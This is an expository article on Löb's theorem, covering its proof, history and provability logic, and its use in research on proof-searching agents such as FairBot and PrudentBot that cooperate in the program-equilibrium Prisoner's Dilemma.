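# Löb's theorem and agents that reason about themselves: cooperation, self-trust and the cost of unbounded computation

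## What does Löb's theorem say, and why is it true?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Roughly, a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it already proves. Martin Löb, a logician then at the University of Leeds, published the theorem in 1955, and logicians built a subject called provability logic around it. In the 2010s, it also drew interest from researchers who study AI systems in the abstract, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that the theorem interests them because it illustrates the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

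Suppose a program chooses its actions by searching for proofs about their consequences, and interacts with other programs that do the same. It then has to reason about proofs, including its own, and Löb's theorem determines much of what it can conclude. Researchers have used the theorem to explain how such programs can cooperate and why they cannot, in general, prove that an improved version of themselves deserves trust. Many of these arguments first appeared for programs with unlimited time to search, and people disagree about how well they apply to machines that anyone could build.

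### Formal systems and the coding of proofs

A formal system S consists of a fixed language, axioms and rules of inference, such that a machine can check whether a text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication. Its axioms give the basic laws for these, together with induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A theorem of S is a sentence that S proves.

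S is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the ordinary whole numbers. Every sound system is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

Nearly all mathematicians take PA to be sound. In *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, describes this confidence as ordinary scientific induction, in which people generalise from the fact that whatever they have proved in PA so far has turned out true. Induction sometimes fails, so it would be nice to have something firmer, such as a proof in PA that PA is sound.

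PA's language can refer directly only to numbers, not to formulas or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel got around this by assigning a code number to every formula, and then to every list of formulas. Coding lists requires a way to store a list of any length in a small, fixed set of numbers, using only arithmetic. *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?* describes Gödel's method, which uses a function β(x, y, i) equal to the remainder when x is divided by 1 + (i + 1)y. To store the list 3, 1, 4, we can take y = 6, so that the divisors for i = 0, 1, 2 are 7, 13 and 19. No two of these have a common factor greater than 1, so the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees an x with any remainders we choose. For example, x = 612 leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 4 when divided by 7, 13 and 19 respectively. The pair (612, 6) therefore represents the list, and "the second entry is 1" becomes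 the statement that 612 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13.

Once lists have codes, "p codes a proof in S of the formula with number n" is an arithmetical condition on p and n, which we can check by calculation for any given pair. We write □P for the sentence "some number p codes a proof in S of P", where the proof may be of any length. That S proves P is a claim we make about S from outside, whereas □P is a sentence in the language of S, which S may prove, refute or leave open. □P is true exactly when S proves P. Löb's theorem addresses the separate question of what S can derive from □P.

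In this notation the consistency statement Con(S) is "not □(0 = 1)".

### The theorem, and why it surprises people

Soundness would mean that the implication □P → P holds for every sentence P. Call this implication, when S itself is to prove it about its own proofs, the self-trust principle (logicians say "reflection"). Löb's theorem tells us exactly which instances S can have:

**If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.**

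There is also a version that S can prove as a single sentence, for each P:

**□(□P → P) → □P.**

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742 and has no known proof. The claim "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" looks weaker, because it seems to involve only PA's reliability on one question and no number theory. Anyone who thinks PA is sound will accept it. But as Yudkowsky points out, we could use a proof of this claim within PA to prove the conjecture itself, since by Löb's theorem PA would then prove the conjecture too.

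If PA is consistent, it does not prove 1 + 2 = 5, so the implication "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" is true because its if-part is false. Yet PA cannot prove this implication. It can prove the corresponding implication for 2 + 2 = 4, but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4 outright. So the self-trust principle is redundant wherever S can prove it, because S proves it for exactly the sentences that S already proves.

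The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference, finds it surprising that a system proves □P → P only when it also proves P. If the axioms are sound, every instance of □P → P is true, so one might have expected a decent system to prove at least a few more of them.

### Henkin's question and the conditions on □

Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had posed in the problem section of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952. Gödel's incompleteness proof rests on a sentence that expresses its own unprovability, and no consistent system of the relevant kind proves that sentence. Henkin asked about a sentence that expresses its own provability. Does S prove it, or is it independent of S? Considering whether the sentence is true doesn't settle this, because it is true if S proves it and false if S doesn't, and neither possibility contradicts itself.

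According to Halbach and Visser's *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula is used to express provability. He accepted any formula F such that S proves F(n) exactly when the formula numbered n has a proof. Henkin then suggested simple examples of how different the formulas meeting this condition can be. Let t be the number of the sentence "t ≠ t, and the formula numbered t is provable", and let F(x) mean "x ≠ t, and the formula numbered x is provable". F meets Kreisel's condition because the only formula it excludes is one that S refutes. Yet F(t), which attributes F to its own number, is refutable because it includes the false claim that t ≠ t. A similar construction gives a provable sentence.

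Henkin was not satisfied. In his 1954 review of Kreisel's paper he objected that such a formula expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even if it happens to pick out the same formulas, and that the question about the straightforward formula was still open. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, took up the straightforward formula. He avoided the problem of saying what it is for a formula to "express" provability by listing properties that any good candidate must have, and then showing that these alone decide the matter. His paper lists five, four of them from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Three suffice, and logicians now call them the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions:

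- *Necessitation*: if S proves P, then S proves □P.
- *Distribution*: S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- *Internal necessitation*: S proves □P → □□P.

Necessitation holds because a proof is a finite object, so if one exists, S can confirm by calculation that its code number passes the test. Distribution holds because a proof of P → Q followed by a proof of P, with Q added as the last line, is a proof of Q, and S can verify that this always works. Internal necessitation is necessitation proved inside S, which means S proves that whenever a proof exists, so does a proof that it exists. This is harder to establish, because the argument in S has to cover S's own checking procedure for all proofs at once. The textbook chapter *On the Theory of Self-Reference* describes proving the conditions for PA as a hard task that has to be done first.

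Necessitation applies only to sentences that S has proved with no assumptions outstanding. It is easily confused with the implication P → □P, which would mean that every truth is provable. S does not prove that implication in general.

The conditions also exclude formulas that only resemble provability predicates. Henkin's doctored formula violates distribution. A better-known variant due to J. Barkley Rosser, which counts a proof of P only if there is no shorter proof of "not P", presumably violates it too. For a consistent system, this variant picks out exactly the same theorems as ordinary provability. But a Rosser-style proof of P → Q and one of P may combine into a proof of Q that is longer than some proof of "not Q", and S cannot rule that out in advance. An exercise in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) asks the reader to show that even a very weak arithmetic proves "0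 = 1 has no Rosser-style proof". So a system can prove something that looks like its own consistency if the notion of proof is strange enough. According to *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026), Kreisel came to hold, apparently because of this episode, that a formula is not a sensible provability predicate unless the system can verify conditions like Löb's, though the paper's account of his motives is openly speculative.

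### The diagonal lemma

The proof needs one more tool, a way to build sentences that refer to themselves. The diagonal lemma provides it: for every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that S proves

ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. Such a ψ is a fixed point of F.

Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and replacing its free variable with the numeral for n. This substitution is a mechanical operation on text, so arithmetic can describe it. Let G(x) be the formula F(d(x)), let g be the code of G, and let ψ be the sentence G(g). Then ψ is F(d(g)). Since G is the formula with code g, d(g) is the code of G(g), which is ψ. So ψ is equivalent to F applied to ψ's own code.

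The sentence refers to itself without using the word "this". It contains a recipe, and carrying out the recipe produces the whole sentence, including the recipe. Programs that print their own source code use the same trick.

### The proof

The proof starts with a sentence P for which S proves □P → P. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then P" gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → P, or in words, "if I am provable, then P". S proves every line of the table.

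| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → P) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → P) → (□□ψ → □P) | distribution |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | internal necessitation |
| 8 | □ψ → □P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □P → P | the hypothesis |
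| 10 | □ψ → P | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | line 10 and the other half of line 1 |
| 12 | □ψ | necessitation, from line 11 |
| 13 | P | lines 10 and 12 |

Lines 1 to 8 hold for every P. They show that S proves that if ψ has a proof then so does P, because given a proof of ψ, one can also prove that ψ is provable, and these two together yield P. The hypothesis is used only at line 9, to get from "P is provable" to P. Line 10 is what ψ expresses, so S proves ψ. S therefore also proves that ψ is provable, and P follows.

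The hypothesis must be a theorem of S, not just an assumption, because line 12 applies necessitation to line 11, which depends on the hypothesis, and necessitation applies only to what S proves without extra assumptions. We therefore can't conclude that S proves (□P → P) → P. If S proved every sentence of this form, it would prove the case where P is 0 = 1, which reduces to □(0 = 1), the statement that S is inconsistent.

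The correct internal version is □(□P → P) → □P, where both the hypothesis and the conclusion are boxed. Halbach and Visser derive this axiom, which we can call A, by applying Löb's rule to A itself. Working in S, suppose □A and □(□P → P). Internal necessitation turns the second supposition into □□(□P → P). By distribution, this combines with □A to give □□P, which combines with □(□P → P) to give □P. S therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's rule S proves A. Conversely, the axiom implies the rule. If S proves □P → P, necessitation gives □(□P → P), the axiom yields □P, and the hypothesis yields P.

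The axiom lets S use Löb's theorem when reasoning about what S proves, which an agent that reasons about other reasoners needs constantly. Löb's paper has only the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Smiley first stated the axiom as a principle of modal logic in 1963, in a paper about the logical basis of ethics. The axiom, distribution, necessitation and ordinary propositional logic together make up a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in these terms. A computer can decide whether any given formula follows from GL, but no computer can do this for PA as a whole.

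Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question: the sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. If S proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem it proves H. Löb had at first applied his method only to this case. A footnote in his paper credits the general theorem to a suggestion by the referee, and Halbach and Visser report that Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been that referee.

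Since S proves H, H is equivalent in S to 0 = 0, and so is every other solution of H ↔ □H. Gödel's sentence, which solves G ↔ ¬□G, is equivalent in S to Con(S). Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin showed independently in the 1970s that whenever the self-reference occurs only inside a □, there is exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and one can write it down without self-reference.

### Curry's paradox, and why no contradiction follows

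Readers who meet ψ for the first time tend to suspect a cheat, and they would be right if it used "true" instead of "provable". Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we are supposing it true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. This argument is called Curry's paradox, after the logician Haskell Curry, and it works for any conclusion. Löb ended his paper with a version of it, again at the referee's suggestion, and noted that it never uses the word "not". The paradox can therefore arise even in systems that have no symbol for negation.

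The paradox depends on passing from "the sentence is true" to the sentence itself. For truth, that step needs no extra assumption. For provability, the corresponding step is □ψ → ψ, an instance of self-trust, which we have not assumed. Löb's proof instead reasons about what is provable until line 8, where it reaches □ψ → □P. It can get from □P to P only if S proves □P → P. If S does, P is a theorem and deriving it is not paradoxical; otherwise, the argument stops at line 8.

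Curry's argument also shows that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, although it can define its own provability. Suppose arithmetic had a formula T such that S proved T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Curry's argument would then work in S, and S would prove everything. So if S is consistent, there is no such formula, a result usually credited to Alfred Tarski.

Some philosophers think this escape is too quick, because it treats provability only as provability in a particular system S. Mathematicians also seem to have an informal notion of proof, tied to no system, on which whatever is provable is true. A letter to Inference replying to Priest accepts that his worry has force, since Gödel's own reasoning appears to rely on the informal notion to reach the conclusion that there is a true but unprovable sentence. I think the formal lesson still holds, whatever the informal notion is. No consistent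 system can contain a predicate that satisfies the three conditions and also the self-trust principle for every sentence.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is 0 = 1. Since S refutes 0 = 1, the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in S to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con(S). By Löb's theorem, if S proves Con(S), then S proves 0 = 1, so a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that a teacher can therefore prove Löb's theorem first and obtain both Gödel's result and the answer to Henkin's question as corollaries.

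One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and many people find this proof easier to remember. Suppose S proves □P → P, and we add "not P" to S as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves "not □P", which means that S does not prove P. It also proves that if S does not prove P, adding "not P" to S creates no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not P" to S produces a contradiction, S proves P. The Alignment Forum's *Löb's theorem* page describes the two theorems as equivalent.

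In a 1933 paper quoted by Halbach and Visser, Gödel observed that general self-trust fails. No system containing arithmetic can prove every instance of □P → P, because the instance for an absurdity would give a proof of the system's consistency. This left open whether only a few peculiar instances fail. Löb showed that S cannot prove □P → P for any sentence P that it does not prove.

It follows that if S is consistent, then S together with the axiom "S is inconsistent" is also consistent. That axiom is false, so the new system is the promised example of one that is consistent but unsound. It also follows that a consistent S never proves "not □P" for any P. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that P is unprovable would amount to proving that S is consistent, which a consistent S cannot do. S can confirm that a proof exists by exhibiting it, but it can never establish that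 no proof of any length exists.

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can verify this by calculation. So if PA proved the conjecture and the conjecture were false, PA would contradict itself. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that *if* PA is consistent, any PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture is right. To prove this without the condition, PA lacks only a proof of its own consistency.

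### Programs that act on proofs

A program's source code is a finite text, so it has a code number, just as a formula does. A run that halts is a finite list of steps, so "Program A, given input B, outputs 1" is an arithmetical sentence, and PA can prove some sentences of this kind. A program can use such proofs by going through all texts in order of length, checking whether each is a PA proof of a given target sentence, and acting when it finds one. The target sentence can be about the program itself, because Kleene's recursion theorem, the programmer's counterpart of the diagonal lemma, allows code to refer to its own code number. The forum post *Loebian cooperation version 2* uses this theorem to define programs that refer to themselves and to each other.

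One of the simplest examples is a program that searches for a PA proof that it outputs 1, and keeps searching until it finds one, at which point it outputs 1. Löb's theorem shows that the program stops, although, as with Henkin's sentence, both answers look coherent at first. Let P be "this program outputs 1". PA proves □P → P, because if a proof of P exists, the search will reach it and the program will output 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the program finds a proof and outputs 1.

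With one digit changed, the program outputs 0 when it finds a proof that it outputs 1. If PA proved that this program outputs 1, the program would find the proof and output 0, and PA could prove that too. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the program runs forever. No real program can search forever, but Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for limited resources.

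The program that outputs 1 shows how Löb's theorem can help: some statements are provable because a proof of them would make them true. Critch, in *Open technical problem*, compares this to a prophecy. If reasoners believe that believing the prophecy would bring it about, they will believe it. In the example, the program's code links proof to truth, and PA can verify that link. Goldbach's conjecture has no such link, because what PA proves has no effect on even numbers. Programs that cooperate when they find a proof of each other's cooperation do have this link, so the theorem applies to them.

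*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) gives a further case, a sentence that expresses its own decidability (the system either proves it or refutes it). The system always proves such a sentence. The paper also warns against inferring that such sentences are true merely because a system proves them, since that inference requires further information, such as the soundness of the system.

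Löb's theorem also rules out general self-trust in a consistent system. Suppose we add □P → P to S as an axiom for every P, with □ now referring to the enlarged system. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system proves every P, including 0 = 1, so an agent that acted on its proofs could justify any action. We can instead add these axioms with □ referring to the original S. If S is sound, the new system is sound and stronger than S, but it still has no general trust in itself. This limit becomes a practical problem when an agent must approve a successor that reasons at least as powerfully as it does. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, posed this problem.

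The restriction also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that □ can stand for knowledge instead of provability, and that Löb's theorem still follows if the logic meets the corresponding conditions. By the proof above, it is enough that the agent knows whatever it can derive, knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows each thing it knows, and has a language containing a sentence like ψ. Such an agent can know "if I know P, then P" only when it knows P.

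## Why do two programs that each demand proof of the other's cooperation cooperate?

Programs that act on proofs can make a statement true by proving it. The best-known use of this comes from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

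| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So two players who reason this way both defect and get 0 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport disputed this conclusion, arguing that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because they are in the same position and will reach the same decision. Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". It is controversial, partly because it isn't clear why similar players must decide alike. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces this vague assumption with a definite one, that each player submits a program,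 which receives the other program's source code as input before it returns C or D.

### Program equilibrium and exact copies

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, as we would expect from the original game. But there are also other equilibria, because submitting a different program changes the input to the opponent's program, and so may change what the opponent does.

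The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

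CliqueBot's weakness is that its test for identity ignores behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that it refuses to cooperate with a program that works in exactly the same way but is formatted differently. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each proposed CliqueBot in the 1980s, but their versions would defect against each other. Howard wrote his in BASIC, while McAfee used the language of recursion theory, according to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*.

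A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with. Critch (2016) calls the reliance on tests for equality "a fragile condition". A better program would work out for itself how an opponent will behave. It could run the opponent's code, but two programs that simply run each other will never finish, so the alternative is to look for a proof of what the opponent will do.

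### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. It needs to refer to its own code, which the recursion theorem allows.

The definition sets no limit on the length of the proof, so if no proof existed, a program that carried out the search would run forever and never defect. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an agent as an arithmetical formula. The agent cooperates if the formula is true of the opponent's code number and defects otherwise. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the same agents as programs with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a proof exists. Nobody could run FairBot under either description. The version that Vladimir Slepnev posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010 does halt, because it stops searching at a fixed proof length.

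If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, since it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does too. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

Most people expect the two programs to defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several presentations, about the version with a proof budget. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out of budget and the program would defect. The poll was informal, but it gives some idea of how strong the intuition is.

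The most common reason for expecting defection was an apparent regress. To prove that the second program cooperates, the first must prove that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates. That seems to require proving that the first finds a proof, and so on, and no finite proof could contain all of these steps. Others noticed that cooperation and defection both seemed self-consistent, and concluded that without a short proof either way, the programs would defect by default.

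### The proof that they cooperate

Take two FairBots, which may have different source code. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA can read off from the two programs that

- □B → A, because the first cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, and
- □A → B, because the second cooperates if there is a proof that the first does.

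Now suppose there is a proof of "A and B". It yields a proof of A and a proof of B, and so by the two implications both programs cooperate. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves

□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA proves A ∧ B. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The proof that both programs cooperate uses only one fact about each program, which is what it does if a certain proof exists. The regress argument wrongly assumes that the proof must follow the two searches step by step. Löb's theorem completes the proof through a sentence that refers to its own provability. That sentence refers back to itself after one step, so the proof has a finite length.

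When the two programs have the same code, mutual cooperation is the only solution, even though mutual defection seemed equally coherent. A and B are then the same sentence, and the definition of FairBot makes A equivalent to □A. This makes A Henkin's sentence, which PA proves.

FairBot also treats the two actions differently, cooperating when a proof exists and defecting by default when none does. Since a consistent PA can't prove that any statement is unprovable, it can never prove that a FairBot will reach its default. The programs therefore end up with whichever outcome they try to prove. Critch and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with the two actions exchanged, shows that two copies with a large enough proof budget defect against each other, even though the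 program sounds more generous than FairBot.

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper on programs that respond to each other's code, divides the argument into two parts, showing first that the two cooperate and then that neither player gains by switching. For the second part, suppose one player switches to another program. If the remaining FairBot cooperates, the new program cooperates too, so the player who switched earns 2 as before. If FairBot defects, that player earns 0 or −1.

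Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. The two versions can even use different formal systems, provided that each system proves everything PA proves and PA can verify this. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example, in which one FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" and the other in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". The two systems contradict each other, but PA's proof that both FairBots cooperate is also a proof in each system. The first FairBot can be exploited, however, because its system is unsound. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and that program defects because PA is consistent.

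### Modal agents and chains of worlds

FairBot's rule has the form "cooperate if X is provable". Barasz and colleagues study a class of agents with rules like this, which they call modal agents. A modal agent's rule is a formula built with "and", "or", "not" and □ from statements about what its opponent does, either against the agent itself or against certain simpler modal agents. Every statement about the opponent must occur inside a □, so the agent's action depends only on which of these statements are provable. FairBot is the rule □(the opponent cooperates with me). DefectBot, which always defects, is the constant "false", and CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is the constant "true". CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because modal agents treat two opponents the same if they provably behave alike.

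When two modal agents play, each agent's action appears in the other's rule, so the rules form a system of equations. For two FairBots, the equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. The fixed-point theorem of de Jongh and Sambin guarantees that such a system has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. We can find it without searching for proofs.

The method uses an imaginary sequence of worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each sentence is either true or false at each world, and **□P is true at a world exactly when P is true at all earlier worlds**. World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every sentence of the form □P is true there, including "PA proves 0 = 1". World 0 therefore represents a strange version of arithmetic in which PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Each later world removes one more fault of this kind.

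Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For the sentences that describe matches between modal agents, there is a simple correspondence:

- PA proves the sentence if it holds at every world.
- PA+n proves the sentence if it holds at world n and all later worlds.
- The sentence is true if it holds from some world onwards.

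In each case the converse is also true, given that PA is sound. We can therefore find out what two agents do by calculating their actions one world at a time until the actions stop changing. This is not circular, because □ refers only to worlds where we have already calculated the actions.

| World | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D |
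| 2 and later | C, C | D, D |

In the first match, each FairBot cooperates at world 0 because everything is provable there. At every later world, each cooperates because the other cooperated at all earlier worlds. Since both cooperate at every world, PA proves that they do. In the second match, FairBot again cooperates at world 0, but DefectBot defects there. FairBot defects from world 1 on because DefectBot has not cooperated at every earlier world.

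Löb's theorem is easier to understand in this picture. Suppose □P → P holds at every world. At world 0, □P holds because there are no earlier worlds, so P holds. At world 1, □P holds because P held at the only earlier world, so P holds there too. By induction, P holds at every world.

The C in the top row of FairBot's match with DefectBot means that PA does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that, PA would have to rule out a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA would contain such a proof if it were inconsistent. PA+1 can rule it out because it has the axiom that PA is consistent.

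### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although it could have defected safely and earned 3. Barasz and colleagues wanted an agent that would take the extra point while still cooperating with FairBot and with itself. They found one and named it PrudentBot. It cooperates with an opponent if both of these hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
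- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on how others treat it. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so it fails the test, and PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, so it and PrudentBot each cooperate if there is a proof that the other does, and Löb's theorem applies as it did to two FairBots.

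PrudentBot's own actions, world by world, are as follows.

| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | C | D | D |
| CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C |

The test needs PA+1 rather than PA because proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search in PA finds nothing, and PA cannot prove that a search for proofs in PA fails. Suppose we changed the second condition to "PA proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot". FairBot would fail this test, so the modified PrudentBot would defect against it, and would defect against its own copies for the same reason. Using a stronger system than PA+1 for the test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. PrudentBot remains unexploitable whichever stronger system we choose, because the first condition still requires a proof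 in PA that the opponent cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it looks only at how its opponent treats it, and not also at how the opponent treats DefectBot. Suppose such an agent and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot must have found a proof that the agent cooperates, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates as well. The agent's choice depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's action towards it, which is the same in both cases, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

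In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post announcing the paper, LaVictoire defends designing an agent that exploits unconditional cooperators, which may seem unpleasant. LaVictoire argues that any natural process that does not predict our actions can be thought of as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and that we do not want an agent to make concessions to rocks because they happened not to fall on it. The paper's example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to infect their friends in return. This argument does not cover opponents whose welfare we care about, but in that case the payoffs would include their welfare, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

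PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but it isn't the best possible agent, and there may be no useful sense in which any agent is. For any program we choose, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. The problem remains even if we consider only modal agents. One of these, TrollBot, cooperates with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Perhaps we can ignore TrollBot, since nobody would write it in order to win.

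A less artificial difficulty comes from variants of FairBot that delay cooperation. For each number K, one such variant defects at worlds 0 to K, whatever its opponent does, and can cooperate only after that. Any modal agent examines a limited number of levels of proof. If it defects against DefectBot, it also defects against this variant when K is large enough, because the two opponents look the same at every level it examines.

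### Computing the outcome of an unlimited search

Each of these agents is defined by a search that no machine could complete, but a machine can work out how any two of them will play because GL, the logic of provability, is decidable. For matches between modal agents, the calculation is also fast.

To see why, we can list every sentence of the form □P in the rules for the match, including the rules of any simpler agents they refer to. All of these sentences are true at world 0. Once one is false at some world, it is false at every later world, because P has already failed at an earlier world. So each sentence can change at most once. What happens at a given world depends only on which of the sentences hold there, so if none changes between one world and the next, none will ever change again. With m sentences on the list, everything has settled by world m.

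The number of steps therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the rules. Deciding arbitrary formulas of GL is harder, because they can contain unspecified statements and may require branching arrangements of worlds. That general problem is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists do not expect to find a polynomial method. A match between two modal agents has no unspecified statements, so a single sequence of worlds is enough.

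Two of the researchers, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that computes these outcomes. It was useful for finding agents as well as checking the theorems. LaVictoire reports that the group found nothing better than an earlier, less satisfactory agent until they had the program. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Berns's 2026 project ModalAgents has since formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The project covers only the agents with unlimited search.

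This calculation does not make FairBot a usable program. It starts from the rules of both agents, but FairBot receives arbitrary source code, and no general procedure can tell whether a piece of code implements a given rule. The outcome may also be impossible to settle even in principle. Barasz and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a pair of programs whose outcome none of the systems PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on can decide.

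### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is not the only route to cooperation. James Payor found a lemma that does the same job with a shorter proof, and Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, used it to show that groups of agents can cooperate. The lemma reads:

**If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.**

In the application, x is the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, a companion post by Critch, reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifiably cooperates, it really does cooperate. The hypothesis is then that the group cooperates if it is verifiably trustworthy. S proves each line of the table.

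| Line | Sentence | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | propositional logic | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution, from line 1 | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the hypothesis | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
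| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from line 4 | The group is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates. |

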